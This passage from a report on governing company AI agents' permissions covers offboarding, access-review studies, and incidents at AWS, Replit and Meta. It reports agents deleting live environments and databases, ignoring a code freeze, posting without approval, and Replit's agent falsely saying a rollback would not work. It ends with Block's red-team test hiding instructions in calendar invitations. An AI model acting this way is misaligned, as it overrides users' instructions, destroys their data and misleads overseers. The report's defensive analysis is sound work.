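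Speed is a concern with agents too, although the Opexus case suggests that a person at a keyboard is already fast enough to defeat most oversight. Muneeb deleted a Homeland Security database two minutes after he began on the first database. A manager who reviews actions at the end of the day would be too late to stop such a deletion, whether an agent or a person made it.

An agent's capacity for tedious work may matter more than its speed. Société Générale's inspectors thought that maintaining the fictitious trades was probably a major workload on top of Kerviel's real job. Banks make traders take holidays because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to be exposed while the trader is away. Kerviel was reluctant to take any, and his managers raised it with him four times without result. After the fraud, the bank tightened its monitoring of holidays, and PwC wanted the minimum for high-risk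 staff in Asia raised from five consecutive days to ten. A trader with an agent could take two weeks off and leave the agent to cancel and replace the fictitious trades, so the bank would have to suspend the agent as well for the holiday rule to work.

The comparison with AI agents starts to fail on motive. Kerviel asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007, ten times what he had received for 2006, and the Akhters wanted to hurt the company that had fired them. An agent doesn't collect a bonus, so checking it for money troubles or resentment won't help a company assess the risk. An employee or an outsider can still use an agent to do deliberate harm, and an agent can also do harm by accident, as the compiler at Tymshare did when it overwrote billing information.

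Fear of punishment doesn't restrain agents either, because they can't go to prison or lose a pension. It presumably restrains most people, though it failed with the Akhters, who had already been to prison for computer crimes. The employee behind an agent can still be punished, but when the agent impersonates the employee, the log looks the same whichever of them acted. A dishonest employee can therefore blame the agent, which could weaken deterrence for people too.

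Agents are easier to suspend than human insiders. Suspending a successful trader over a bookkeeping discrepancy is a drastic step, and understandably nobody at Société Générale took it. Suspending an agent only delays its work, so a company could do it at every serious alert and restart the agent once someone has verified the explanation.

A company can also erase what an agent has learned. Kerviel took his knowledge of the controls with him to the trading desk, and no access review could have removed it. If a middle-office employee's agent has saved notes on which checks run on which days, the company can delete them when the employee moves to trading, provided it knows they exist. The employee will still remember a good deal.

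### When the employee leaves

Firing an employee doesn't automatically stop the employee's agent. Suppose Novak's company fires Novak at 4:50 pm and immediately disables Novak's account, as Opexus did for Sohaib. New log-ins will fail, but the agent may be able to keep working without logging in again.

Under impersonation, the agent may be working in a browser session that Novak opened that morning. Some services check whether an account is valid only at log-in, so they keep accepting the session until it expires. Under delegation, the payment system may likewise keep accepting the agent's token if it doesn't check with the company's login service. If Novak's agent has passed part of its authority to a second agent, the company must also cancel that grant, which takes separate technical steps. An agent with its own account keeps working after Novak's account is disabled.

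Scheduled tasks are the easiest to forget. Suppose Novak told the agent to email a list of supplier balances to Novak's private address every Friday, for use when working from home. This was harmless while Novak worked there, but if the agent has its own account, the list will keep arriving after Novak has joined a competitor. A resentful employee could leave a more harmful task, such as one that deletes files unless the employee cancels it each week. An employee with an agent could therefore set up the deletions before being dismissed, while the Akhters had to act in the hour after their dismissal.

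It's safer to stop the agent, have someone read its list of tasks, and set up the few that are still needed again under a new employee's authority. Other people may depend on some of those tasks. If the agent pays the cleaning company every month, for example, the accounts department will want that to continue. Keeping the whole agent running under a new owner would be quicker, but it repeats the shortcut of copying a colleague's permissions, because the new owner gets every grant Novak ever approved and any instruction Novak left behind.

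All this requires a record of which agents each employee has, what the agents can reach and what they're scheduled to do. A personnel system that closes one account per person will miss an agent that a marketing manager connected through a consent screen. Opexus told both brothers they were fired while one of them still had a working account. To avoid this, a company should suspend the employee's agents, sessions and tokens before the termination meeting starts. It should also collect the laptop, since an agent that runs on it may have kept copies of whatever it has read.

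## Access reviews: an experiment with 102 reviewers

A company that has listed its employees' agents and what each can access still has to decide which of those permissions should continue. For employees' own permissions, companies mostly make this decision through access reviews. There is little research on how well reviewers decide, but it includes a controlled experiment and the full results of one company's review.

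### Who reviews what, and which rules require it

The reviewer is usually the employee's supervisor but can also be the person responsible for the permission, such as an application's administrator (Groll, 2025, *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*). Neither necessarily understands both the employee's job and the permission.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, name four sets of rules that lead companies to hold these reviews: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts; HIPAA, a US law on health information; Basel III, an international standard for banks; and MaRisk, the German financial regulator's risk management rules for banks. All four cover far more than access. In practice, the request for a review often comes from auditors, who want a documented decision for each permission.

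A yearly review is usually enough, but Baumer and colleagues note that some companies hold one every quarter in case too few managers take part. In a survey by Zluri, 47% of 215 respondents said their companies held reviews quarterly and 27% monthly. Zluri sells software for managing access and surveyed only US companies that hold reviews, so the typical company may well review access less often. Schira (2018), in *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, suggests basing the frequency on risk, such as reviewing permissions for high-risk transactions quarterly and read-only access yearly.

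### What 102 students did with 160 permissions

Baumer and colleagues wanted to know whether reviewers would revoke more permissions if the review software preselected an answer for them. They recruited 102 students in Germany, mostly from business informatics and IT security, and asked each to play the busy head of a marketing department. A one-page description explained what the department's three teams did. It said, for example, that the graphic designers needed Photoshop and that a trainee had moved from graphic design to social media. Each student decided whether to revoke each of the same 160 permissions. Half were excessive, and a careful reader could identify them from the description.

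The researchers assigned the students at random to three groups of 34. One group saw "approve" already selected for every permission, another saw "remove", and the third saw no selection. Everyone could change the answers.

| Preselected answer | Permissions kept | Excessive ones revoked (of 80) | Needed ones revoked (of 80) | Excessive share of those kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
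| None | 57.8% | 60 | 8 | 21.0% | 26 min |
| Approve | 58.7% | 59 | 7 | 20.8% | 19 min |
| Remove | 51.8% | 64 | 13 | 22.9% | 21 min |
| All students | 56.1% | 61 | 9 | 21.6% | 22 min |

The two columns of counts are worked out from the study's averages. The rest are its own figures.

The students reduced excessive permissions from 50% of the list to 21.6% of the permissions they kept. They still kept too many, even though no real person would lose access and the right answer was to revoke half. Baumer and colleagues suspect a bias towards the status quo, which would also explain why preselecting "approve" barely changed the share of permissions the students kept.

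Preselecting "remove" did change behaviour. Students in that group revoked about ten more permissions each than those with no preselection, but around half of the extra revocations hit permissions that employees needed. Since half the list was excessive, picking the extra ones at random would have done about as well. (The paper's text says this group revoked fewer excessive permissions than the neutral group, but its averages imply slightly more. The 22.9% is an average of individual percentages, and this group's percentages varied twice as widely. One student in it rejected everything.)

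Statistical tests found a difference between the groups in the number of revocations but found no difference in the quality of those revocations. This is weak evidence that defaults don't affect quality, because with 34 students per group, the study had a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and only a 13% chance of detecting a small one.

Both preselections saved time, and the students who saw "remove" found the task less frustrating than the neutral group did. Slower students were no more accurate overall. But the six who finished in six minutes or less left the department worse off on average than before the review, by the study's accuracy measure.

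### How far the result carries over

Two of the four researchers, Baumer and Kern, worked at Nexis, whose commercial review tool the students used. Nexis benefits from evidence that reviews need better software. However, the researchers reported that a simple setting in the tool failed to improve quality, and they published their data.

The student sample is a bigger problem, though it's hard to say which way it biases the result. Real managers know their staff, which should help, but the students had a page that contained the answers, only one list to get through and no risk of annoying a colleague. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed recalled that when a company required a written note for each permission under review, one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

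The balanced data matter most. Only about one in eight of the students' revocations was a mistake, partly because half the permissions on the list were excessive. Baumer and colleagues asked ten German specialists, including six consultants, what share of permissions is excessive in medium-sized and large organisations, and the average answer was 22.8%. With that share and the same error rates, about a third of the students' revocations would be mistakes. A manager who gets complaints about that many revocations will probably revoke fewer permissions next time.

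### A real review with 855 reviewers

Groll's dissertation reprints a 2021 study of a quarterly access review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees. The review covered 10,891 employees and 13 applications. Its 855 reviewers had to make 71,464 decisions, about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, revoked 887 (1.2%) and left 3,461 undecided.

Baumer and colleagues compare the 1.2% with the specialists' 22.8% and take the gap as a sign that reviewers miss most of the excess. They may be right, but the comparison is weak because the 1.2% is a count from one company, while the 22.8% is an average of ten people's guesses about companies in general. A company that reviews access every quarter may also have removed much of the excess in earlier rounds. Schira points out that a very low removal rate can mean either extremely good controls or tired reviewers.

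There is some direct evidence that reviewers wrongly approve permissions. Groll and colleagues wrote software that learned each reviewer's habits and predicted how that person would have decided other reviewers' cases. The simulated reviewers then voted on every approval, and the votes of those with experience of similar cases counted for more. In one large application, the software flagged 33 of 34,744 approvals, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. Four of the flagged approvals involved two people who had already left the company. Their manager knew this and revoked all their permissions on his or her own list, but nobody had told the system administrator, who approved the rest.

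The researchers deliberately set the software to flag only a few clear cases, so the figure of 33 is a poor guide to how many wrong approvals there were. Groll, Kern and Fuchs, who carried out the study with a university colleague, also worked at Nexis. The experiment and the field case therefore come from largely the same group of people, and an independent replication of either would be useful.

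### Half a million decisions about agents

A company with 10,000 agents holding 50 grants each would have 500,000 decisions to make. The students took 22 minutes for 160 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, the review would take about 1,150 hours.

That comes to seven minutes per agent. With one agent per employee, a manager with a team of ten could finish in a little over an hour. Manual oversight is possible at that scale, although Microsoft tells customers that they will have thousands or even millions of agents and that "manual oversight isn't possible". But a reviewer can establish little in the eight seconds spent on each decision. If each decision took two minutes, enough for a quick question to the employee, the review would need nearly 17,000 hours, roughly what ten people work in a year.

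At the specialists' rate of 22.8%, 114,000 of the 500,000 grants would be excessive. The table shows what would happen to these excessive grants if reviewers acted like those at the European company, and if they acted like the students.

| Reviewers act like | Grants revoked | Excessive grants left | Needed grants revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European company's | 6,000 | 108,000 | None (assumed) |
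| The students | 132,000 | 27,000 | 45,000 |

Both rows assume that agents' grants are excessive at the rate the specialists guess for employees' permissions. The true share could be much higher where employees accept whatever a consent screen offers. The first row also assumes that every revocation was correct, which overstates the reviewers' accuracy. The second assumes that students' error rates also apply to managers and to reviews of agents. The numbers therefore show only a rough pattern. Cautious reviewers leave nearly all the excess grants in place, while bold ones revoke an average of four or five needed grants per agent, breaking something for most agents.

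A list of grants is also a poor description of an agent. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover both what an agent has done and which unauthorised effects remain possible, but the usual review screen shows neither. A reviewer might approve "read customer records" and "send email" in 16 seconds without noticing that together they let the agent email the customer list to a stranger.

### Letting unused grants expire

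In an ordinary review, access may stay in place if the manager does nothing. With an expiry date, it lapses unless someone renews it. The European company's reviewers left almost four times as many permissions undecided as they revoked, so letting undecided access lapse would have removed far more permissions than the reviewers did. GitLab's *Access Review Procedure* has a similar rule for the software company's own staff. If a reviewer flags someone's access and can't agree with that person's manager within seven days, GitLab removes it.

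Expiry based on use should be more accurate than the "remove" setting in the experiment, because it uses information about the individual grant. The products on offer are cruder. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy* summarises a policy that Microsoft was previewing in autumn 2026 for Entra, its system for managing identities and access. The policy notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This is a sensible way to clear out forgotten agents, but it applies to the whole agent, so one that checks a mailbox every hour will never count as inactive, even if it hasn't used its payment permission for a year.

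Even a rule for individual grants would have trouble distinguishing the grants an agent needs from those it merely uses. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, a model used a leftover permission to send a message to an outside address. A rule that renews every grant in use would have renewed that permission because of the message. Scheduled tasks cause a milder version of the problem, since an agent can keep using a grant every Friday to produce a report that nobody reads.

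The product also has to enforce expiry. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests in which researchers granted permissions to agents, revoked them and repeated the task to see whether it failed. They found that in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, an old task kept its permission to delete files after the user began a new one, contrary to the product's warning. Anyone who restarted the old task got the permission back. A company can run the same test in an afternoon before it relies on an expiry setting.

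Expiry is probably the best of the four alternatives to periodic review to try first, with exceptions for emergency and year-end permissions. It doesn't rely on a hurried manager's judgement, and employees who lose a permission they need will ask for it back.

### Reviewing when the tools or the task change

Schira recommends that companies review a person's access when their role or permissions change, and use the fixed-interval review only to catch what those reviews missed. This splits the work into smaller pieces, and managers get each question when they are likely to know the answer.

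The equivalent for agents is to require new approval when the agent changes. Surapani and colleagues list new tools, changes to a tool's schema (the description of what it accepts and returns) and new sub-agents as triggers. Zhou and Zhang likewise want companies to reassess an agent's authority as its workflow changes. Both papers survey other people's work, and neither tests how many bad grants reapproval would catch.

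A change of task is much harder to detect than a change of tools, which software can record when someone connects the new tool. When an employee moves to another department, the personnel system records the move. But when Novak, the accounts clerk, stops asking the agent to pay invoices and starts asking it to plan the office party, only the text of the requests changes. Nothing triggers an access review, and the agent keeps its permission to make payments. Companies could use a language model to detect such shifts in the requests, but that would mean monitoring what employees write, and the model would make mistakes.

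Triggers can also create too much work. If each of the 10,000 agents gained one new tool a month and each change reopened all 50 grants, reviewers would face six million decisions a year, three times as many as under a full quarterly review. Reviewing only the new tool and the combinations it makes possible would keep the number manageable. In Novak's case, adding an email tool to an agent that can read supplier records deserves a second look, while adding a calendar probably doesn't.

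### A named human owner

An access review needs someone who can answer for the agent. Entra requires a company to name a "sponsor" when it creates an agent identity, according to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*. The sponsor is the person accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should keep its access. Confusingly, Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator who manages the agent's credentials and settings. Sponsors take part in access reviews but have no technical administrative access.

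A sponsor can disable or delete an agent but can't re-enable or restore it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This applies least privilege well, since a careless sponsor can only reduce what agents do. It may also make sponsors hesitate to stop an agent, because they have to ask an administrator to undo a mistake.

The employee who uses a personal agent is its obvious sponsor because they know best what it is for, but they also have the most to lose if its access is revoked. Self-review therefore has the same weakness as Société Générale's practice of letting Kerviel approve the earnings of his own trading account. A reasonable compromise is for the employee to state what each sensitive grant is for and the manager to confirm it, while low-risk grants expire.

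Requiring a named sponsor when an agent is created doesn't guarantee that the sponsor will still know about the agent a year later. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that when a sponsor leaves, their agents transfer silently to a new sponsor unless the company has set up automatic emails to the departing sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors. Without those emails, the new sponsor is in much the same position as the European company's system administrator, who approved access for people who had left. Microsoft's pages describe how sponsorship works but offer no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

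### Reviewing only the exceptions

Review by exception means that software checks every agent against a set of rules and people review only those that break one. Microsoft (2026) described such rules to customers in March. They can flag agents that are inactive, have no owner, show signs of risk or breach a policy, and then notify someone or disable the agent. Periodic confirmation took longer to automate. When a customer asked in May about requiring people to confirm periodically that they still used their agents, Microsoft (2026) replied that companies handled this manually. Daily.Entra.News records that by autumn Microsoft was previewing policies for this too.

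Groll and colleagues still provide the best measurement of flagging software, and it concerns employees' access. Of their 33 flags, 30 were correct, but the flags covered fewer than one approval in a thousand. If only 5% of the approvals in that application were wrong, that would be more than 1,700 wrong approvals. A looser setting would have flagged more and presumably raised more false alarms.

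Comparison with peers also misses surplus permissions that everyone shares, and a looser setting can't fix this. The software finds permissions that one person has and similar people lack. If 10,000 employees click through the same consent screen, their agents all receive the same surplus permissions, and none of them stands out. Someone has to judge the standard bundle itself, which takes one decision instead of 10,000 and is likely the most valuable hour anyone could spend on the review.

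AI could in principle advise on every grant. In September 2025 Microsoft introduced an Access Review Agent for employees' permissions and conceded that reviews were "often a checkbox exercise". The agent checked whether the person had signed in, still worked at the company, had recently changed jobs or differed from others with the same access. It used a fixed scoring formula to recommend "approve" or "deny", and a language model to explain the recommendation and answer the reviewer's questions in a chat. It could handle at most 35 decisions per review, so the 500,000 above would have needed more than 14,000 reviews.

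Microsoft ended the preview on 27 March 2026 without a general release, citing customer feedback, and said it would build the lessons into its ordinary reviews. The notice gives no accuracy figures. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft's guidance for one kind of review still had a simpler rule, which recommends approving anyone who has signed in during the past 30 days and denying everyone else. This rule would always recommend approving an agent that signs in every hour.

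Baumer and colleagues' data give a rough idea of what good advice could achieve. They regrouped the students' decisions by whether the preselected answer happened to be right. Of the permissions students kept, 17.8% were excessive when it was right and 23.8% when it was wrong. The students had no reason to trust the preselection, since it was the same for every item. Managers might follow an AI system's advice much more closely, which would help if the advice were good and do more damage if it weren't. Microsoft's agent also used decisions from previous reviews as a signal, so years of hasty approvals could have counted in favor of approving again.

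Direct evidence on AI assistance comes from a related task. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports on a Microsoft trial in which 162 identity administrators worked, with or without an AI agent, on policies for when and how people may log in. The trial therefore doesn't show whether AI would help a manager spot an unnecessary permission, and Bono, Cheng and Lozano describe the evidence on AI agents in identity governance as limited.

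Handing the whole review to AI could also weaken security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that having one AI agent act and another review the action is less secure than having two people do so. It offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible, particularly if both agents run on the same model and the same misleading text can fool both. Auditors may also object. Four of Baumer and colleagues' ten specialists doubted that even a preselected answer would satisfy compliance rules, and some asked whether accepting one was really a decision.

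A security team could test its reviewers, whether people or software, by adding a few grants it knows to be excessive to every review and counting how many the reviewers catch. Businesses that pay crowds of workers to label images often run a similar check, using items whose correct label they already know. The security team would have to use harmless grants or fake entries and keep the answers from the reviewers.

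## Agents working with staff access at Amazon and Meta

A review of the permissions granted to agents can miss access that an agent borrows from an employee. Borrowed access seems to have contributed to a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure without needing any sensitive access, because an employee followed its advice.

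### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending on Amazon's cloud, for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions as that engineer. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

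Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February that blamed user error and a misconfigured role. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

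| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A customer-facing system | Cost Explorer, in one region |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated an environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Access | Kiro had its operator's permissions | The engineer's role was too broad |
| Second approver | Not required | Required since the outage |
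| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | User error |
| Another outage involving AI | Yes, with the tool Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

The two accounts agree on more than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence, and both accounts describe an engineer with extensive access. The most quoted detail, the deletion, comes from anonymous sources, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address it.

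The dispute over another outage is mostly about where it happened. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

A smaller dispute concerns the scale of the outage. According to the rebuttal, it affected one region out of 39 worldwide. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer was down across AWS's separate Chinese system. Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and often criticizes Amazon's publicity. AWS told The Decoder that the outage affected one of its two regions in mainland China. Both accounts could be right if the affected region also runs Cost Explorer for the other.

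### User error or AI error

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error" because an engineer with the same role could have caused it by typing the same commands. That's true, and it shows that the role's permissions were at fault. It doesn't rule out a fault in the agent, because the engineer would also have had to decide that deleting a live environment was a sensible way to make the change, as Kiro did, according to the newspaper's sources.

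Dividing the blame properly would require comparing how often engineers with that role delete a live environment with how often Kiro does when given the same role and tasks. Amazon hasn't published those figures. It told the Financial Times it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It may be right, but it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells Kiro.

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. If the agent did delete the environment, either someone had changed that setting or an engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request closely. A company could lock the setting, but it is harder to prevent engineers from approving harmful requests.

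Quinn accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect a product. That may be fair, but Amazon's diagnosis, which faults the role rather than the agent, is more useful to a company setting permissions. The company can narrow the role, which limits the damage whatever the agent gets wrong. Fixing the agent would take a better model, which most companies can't build and which would still make some mistakes.

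The phrase "broader than expected" also suggests that nobody had checked what the role allowed. The outage may therefore be a real example of the risk Oso and Cyera warned about, an agent using a dormant permission, but only if engineers hadn't been using that permission themselves.

### Why a two-person rule fails when the agent counts as its operator

Software normally enforces a two-person rule by account. When an engineer submits a change to a live system, the software holds it until someone with a different account approves it. It's unclear why the usual approval didn't apply at AWS in December. But most of these rules have exceptions, such as for emergencies, and an agent that counts as part of its operator gets all the operator's exceptions.

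A company can defend letting an experienced engineer act alone because the engineer has to think of each command before typing it. When an agent issues the commands, the engineer may not know which one comes next and may learn about a deletion only from its effects. The company made the exception because it trusted the engineer's judgement, but the agent can use the exception without that judgement.

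Giving the agent its own account doesn't solve this alone. If the agent submits a change and the engineer who runs it approves, the software records two accounts, but only one person has looked at the change. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer misses one bad change in 20 and a colleague who checks independently misses the same share. Together they would miss one in 400, while an engineer who approves their own agent's work would still miss one in 20. The rule therefore needs to require approval from a person other than the agent's operator.

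Mandatory peer review restores a second person's approval, but its value depends on what that person approves. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who must approve each change will see a planned deletion before it happens, but if the colleague only approves access for an afternoon, the agent can delete the environment during that time without further review.

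The colleague reviewing the code also has to pay attention. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says people were relying on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing code. Reviewers may also be in short supply. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Quinn argues that peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off.

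### Giving the agent less access than the engineer

Peer review doesn't narrow the role's permissions. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. A less drastic option is to let the engineer keep a permission but withhold it from the agent.

By October 2026 AWS offered a way to do this. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) describes context keys that separate human actions from agent actions. A context key is information about a request that an access policy can check. A company could let an engineer delete an environment but refuse the same command from the engineer's agent. This rule would have stopped the deletion the Financial Times described if the system had recognised that the request came from an agent. The system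 might not recognise an agent that types commands into the engineer's own terminal.

For some jobs, an agent would lose very little if it needed approval for everything except reading data. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the live systems behind Kiro. In one case, it diagnosed a 2:33 am alarm in under 14 minutes and left the engineer on call to decide what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so about three in 100 would need approval. Somarouthu calls the reads "safe, reversible". They don't change the systems, but nobody can reverse a disclosure if the agent passes on what it has read.

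An incident at Replit in July 2025 shows the same problem in a simpler form. Replit's agent writes software from plain-language requests, and Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out when it deleted the live database. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on code changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show him every proposed change first. No permissions enforced these instructions, so the agent could ignore them. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

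Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. This should inconvenience users little, since development work rarely requires deleting live data.

Separation helps less when the task itself involves production. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course data, which AWS support later helped him restore. Removing the duplicates required some permission to delete, so a lock on the live database that only a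 person could remove would have been more useful than a ban on deletion.

### The answer on Meta's forum

Narrower permissions for the agent would have helped much less at Meta. In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was inaccurate, and an employee who acted on it left sensitive company and user data open to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

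Reports of the incident differ on how much the agent did. The Information describes a "rogue" agent whose unapproved action led to the exposure. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* says an agent "acting on its own" triggered the breach, but also explains that a second employee followed the agent's advice. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson who said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson blamed the engineer who acted on the answer, saying the engineer could have known better or made other checks.

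These accounts mostly fit together. Posting an answer is an action, and Meta doesn't deny in its statement that the agent posted it without approval. But a person made the change that exposed the data, so it's misleading to suggest that the agent exposed the data itself. Meta's assurance that no user data was "mishandled" should also be read narrowly. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the access, according to The Decoder, but unauthorised employees could still have looked at the data.

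Least privilege could have limited the agent to drafting answers, which would have given the engineer a chance to spot the mistake before posting. But the engineer might equally have posted the answer unchanged, and the employee who followed it would still have been able to expose the data. That employee presumably needed this permission for work. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". At AWS, by contrast, the agent could not have done such damage without the engineer's permissions.

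Labeling the post as AI-generated didn't prevent the harm either, and Meta says the employee's reply showed they knew an AI had written it. Requiring a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive data to more staff would have been more promising, because the rule would apply no matter who or what suggested the change.

Amazon had a similar case that month. Its retail site suffered four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, Roytburg reports. Amazon again disputed how large a part AI had played. It said AI tools were involved in only one of the recent incidents, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents, but the reference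 was removed before the meeting.

Amazon stressed that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, so a rule requiring review of such code wouldn't have caught the wiki mistake. Fortune (2026) describes a broader reported plan for senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. A rule covering all AI-assisted changes would be hard to enforce, because if an engineer reads an agent's advice and types the change by hand, the log looks like ordinary human work.

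### Mapping reach through several actors

An ordinary list of the Meta agent's permissions would not have shown that the agent could contribute to a data exposure. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find such routes to exposure in advance. Parisel's "least autonomy" extends least privilege, which covers what an agent can access, to include what becomes possible when the agent's permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence.

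The model is a graph in which each node is an agent and each arrow shows possible influence. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write to something V reads, or if the two can message each other directly. The link must also score at or above a threshold the company chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything that it or any agent it can reach by following the arrows may do.

The score measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure and how sensitive they are:

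$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, a division at 1 and a department at 2. F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. For two resources with a factor of 1.75, the score is 0.875 if they are in different divisions, about 0.219 if they are in the same division but different departments, and about 0.055 if they are in the same department. For agents connected through a shared resource, the score of an arrow from U to V is the highest score for any pair of resources where U can write to the first and V can read the second.

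Parisel's graph includes only AI agents. To represent something like the Meta incident, it has to include people too. Suppose a company has a forum in its Staff Services division, and its logs, queue of requested changes and access rules belong to different departments of its Operations division. The logs and access rules have a sensitivity factor of 1.75.

| Actor | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
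| Forum agent | Forum | Forum |
| Engineer | Forum, logs | Change queue |
| Deployment agent | Change queue, access rules | Access rules |

The forum agent writes posts that the engineer reads, so the two have a point of contact. Their highest score is 0.875, for the forum and the logs. The engineer writes requests that the deployment agent reads, and their highest score is 0.21875, for the queue and the access rules. Parisel sets the threshold at 0.21875 in his own worked example. At that threshold, both arrows count, so there is a route from the forum agent through the engineer to the deployment agent.

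The forum agent's effective autonomy therefore includes changing the access rules, although an access review would show only that it can read and write on the forum. This doesn't mean the agent can order the change, since the engineer may ignore its post. Parisel describes effective autonomy as a worst case for screening, and a route as a reason for someone to look more closely.

The example also shows how sensitive the arrows are to the threshold. If the queue and the access rules belonged to the same department, their score would fall to about 0.055, below the threshold, and the second arrow would disappear. The danger would be the same, because the engineer could still ask for the change and the deployment agent could still make it.

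Adding people can also produce far too many warnings. If 10,000 employees read the forum, the forum agent gets an arrow to each one who can also read something sensitive in another division. Its effective autonomy could then cover most of the company. A security team would do better to start with the few permissions that can cause serious harm, such as changing access rules, and work backwards from the people who hold them to those whose advice they rely on.

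The model would add little in the AWS case. It scores reading a resource the same as deleting it, and its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability, which is what AWS's customers lost. It also doesn't record time or the order of events. Parisel demonstrates the model on an invented company and leaves the accuracy of its warnings to future work.

It does identify a weakness in peer review, however. It flags a pattern called "decision manipulation", where an agent can influence whoever approves its access. An agent that writes the request its reviewer reads fits this pattern if the link scores high enough. Applied strictly, the model would therefore reject many ordinary peer reviews of agents' work, which goes too far. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary may approve "refresh the environment" without realising that the first step is to delete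 it. The deployment software could instead give the reviewer its own list of what the change will delete.

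## Outsiders steering a company's own AI tools: Block's test and the Binance theft

When an outsider influences an employee's agent, the agent's permissions stay the same, but someone is now looking for the most damaging way to use them. No outsider was trying to cause the incidents at Amazon and Meta. Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, tested this kind of attack on its own staff. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and used one of its internal AI tools in the theft.

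### Three campaigns against Block's staff

Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes a test of goose, an open-source agent that Block developed and its employees use for programming and other work. Block's security staff posed as attackers and tried to get goose to download and run an imitation of an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other data from a computer.

In the first campaign, the testers hid instructions in calendar invitations and waited for employees to ask goose about their day. The calendar service limited them to about 50 invitations a day, and after about five days no copy of goose had fetched the program. Luck played a large part in this result. Employees could choose from many language models, so instructions that worked on one might fail on another. An update to the calendar tool also made it fetch the wrong dates, so the invitation often never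 reached goose.

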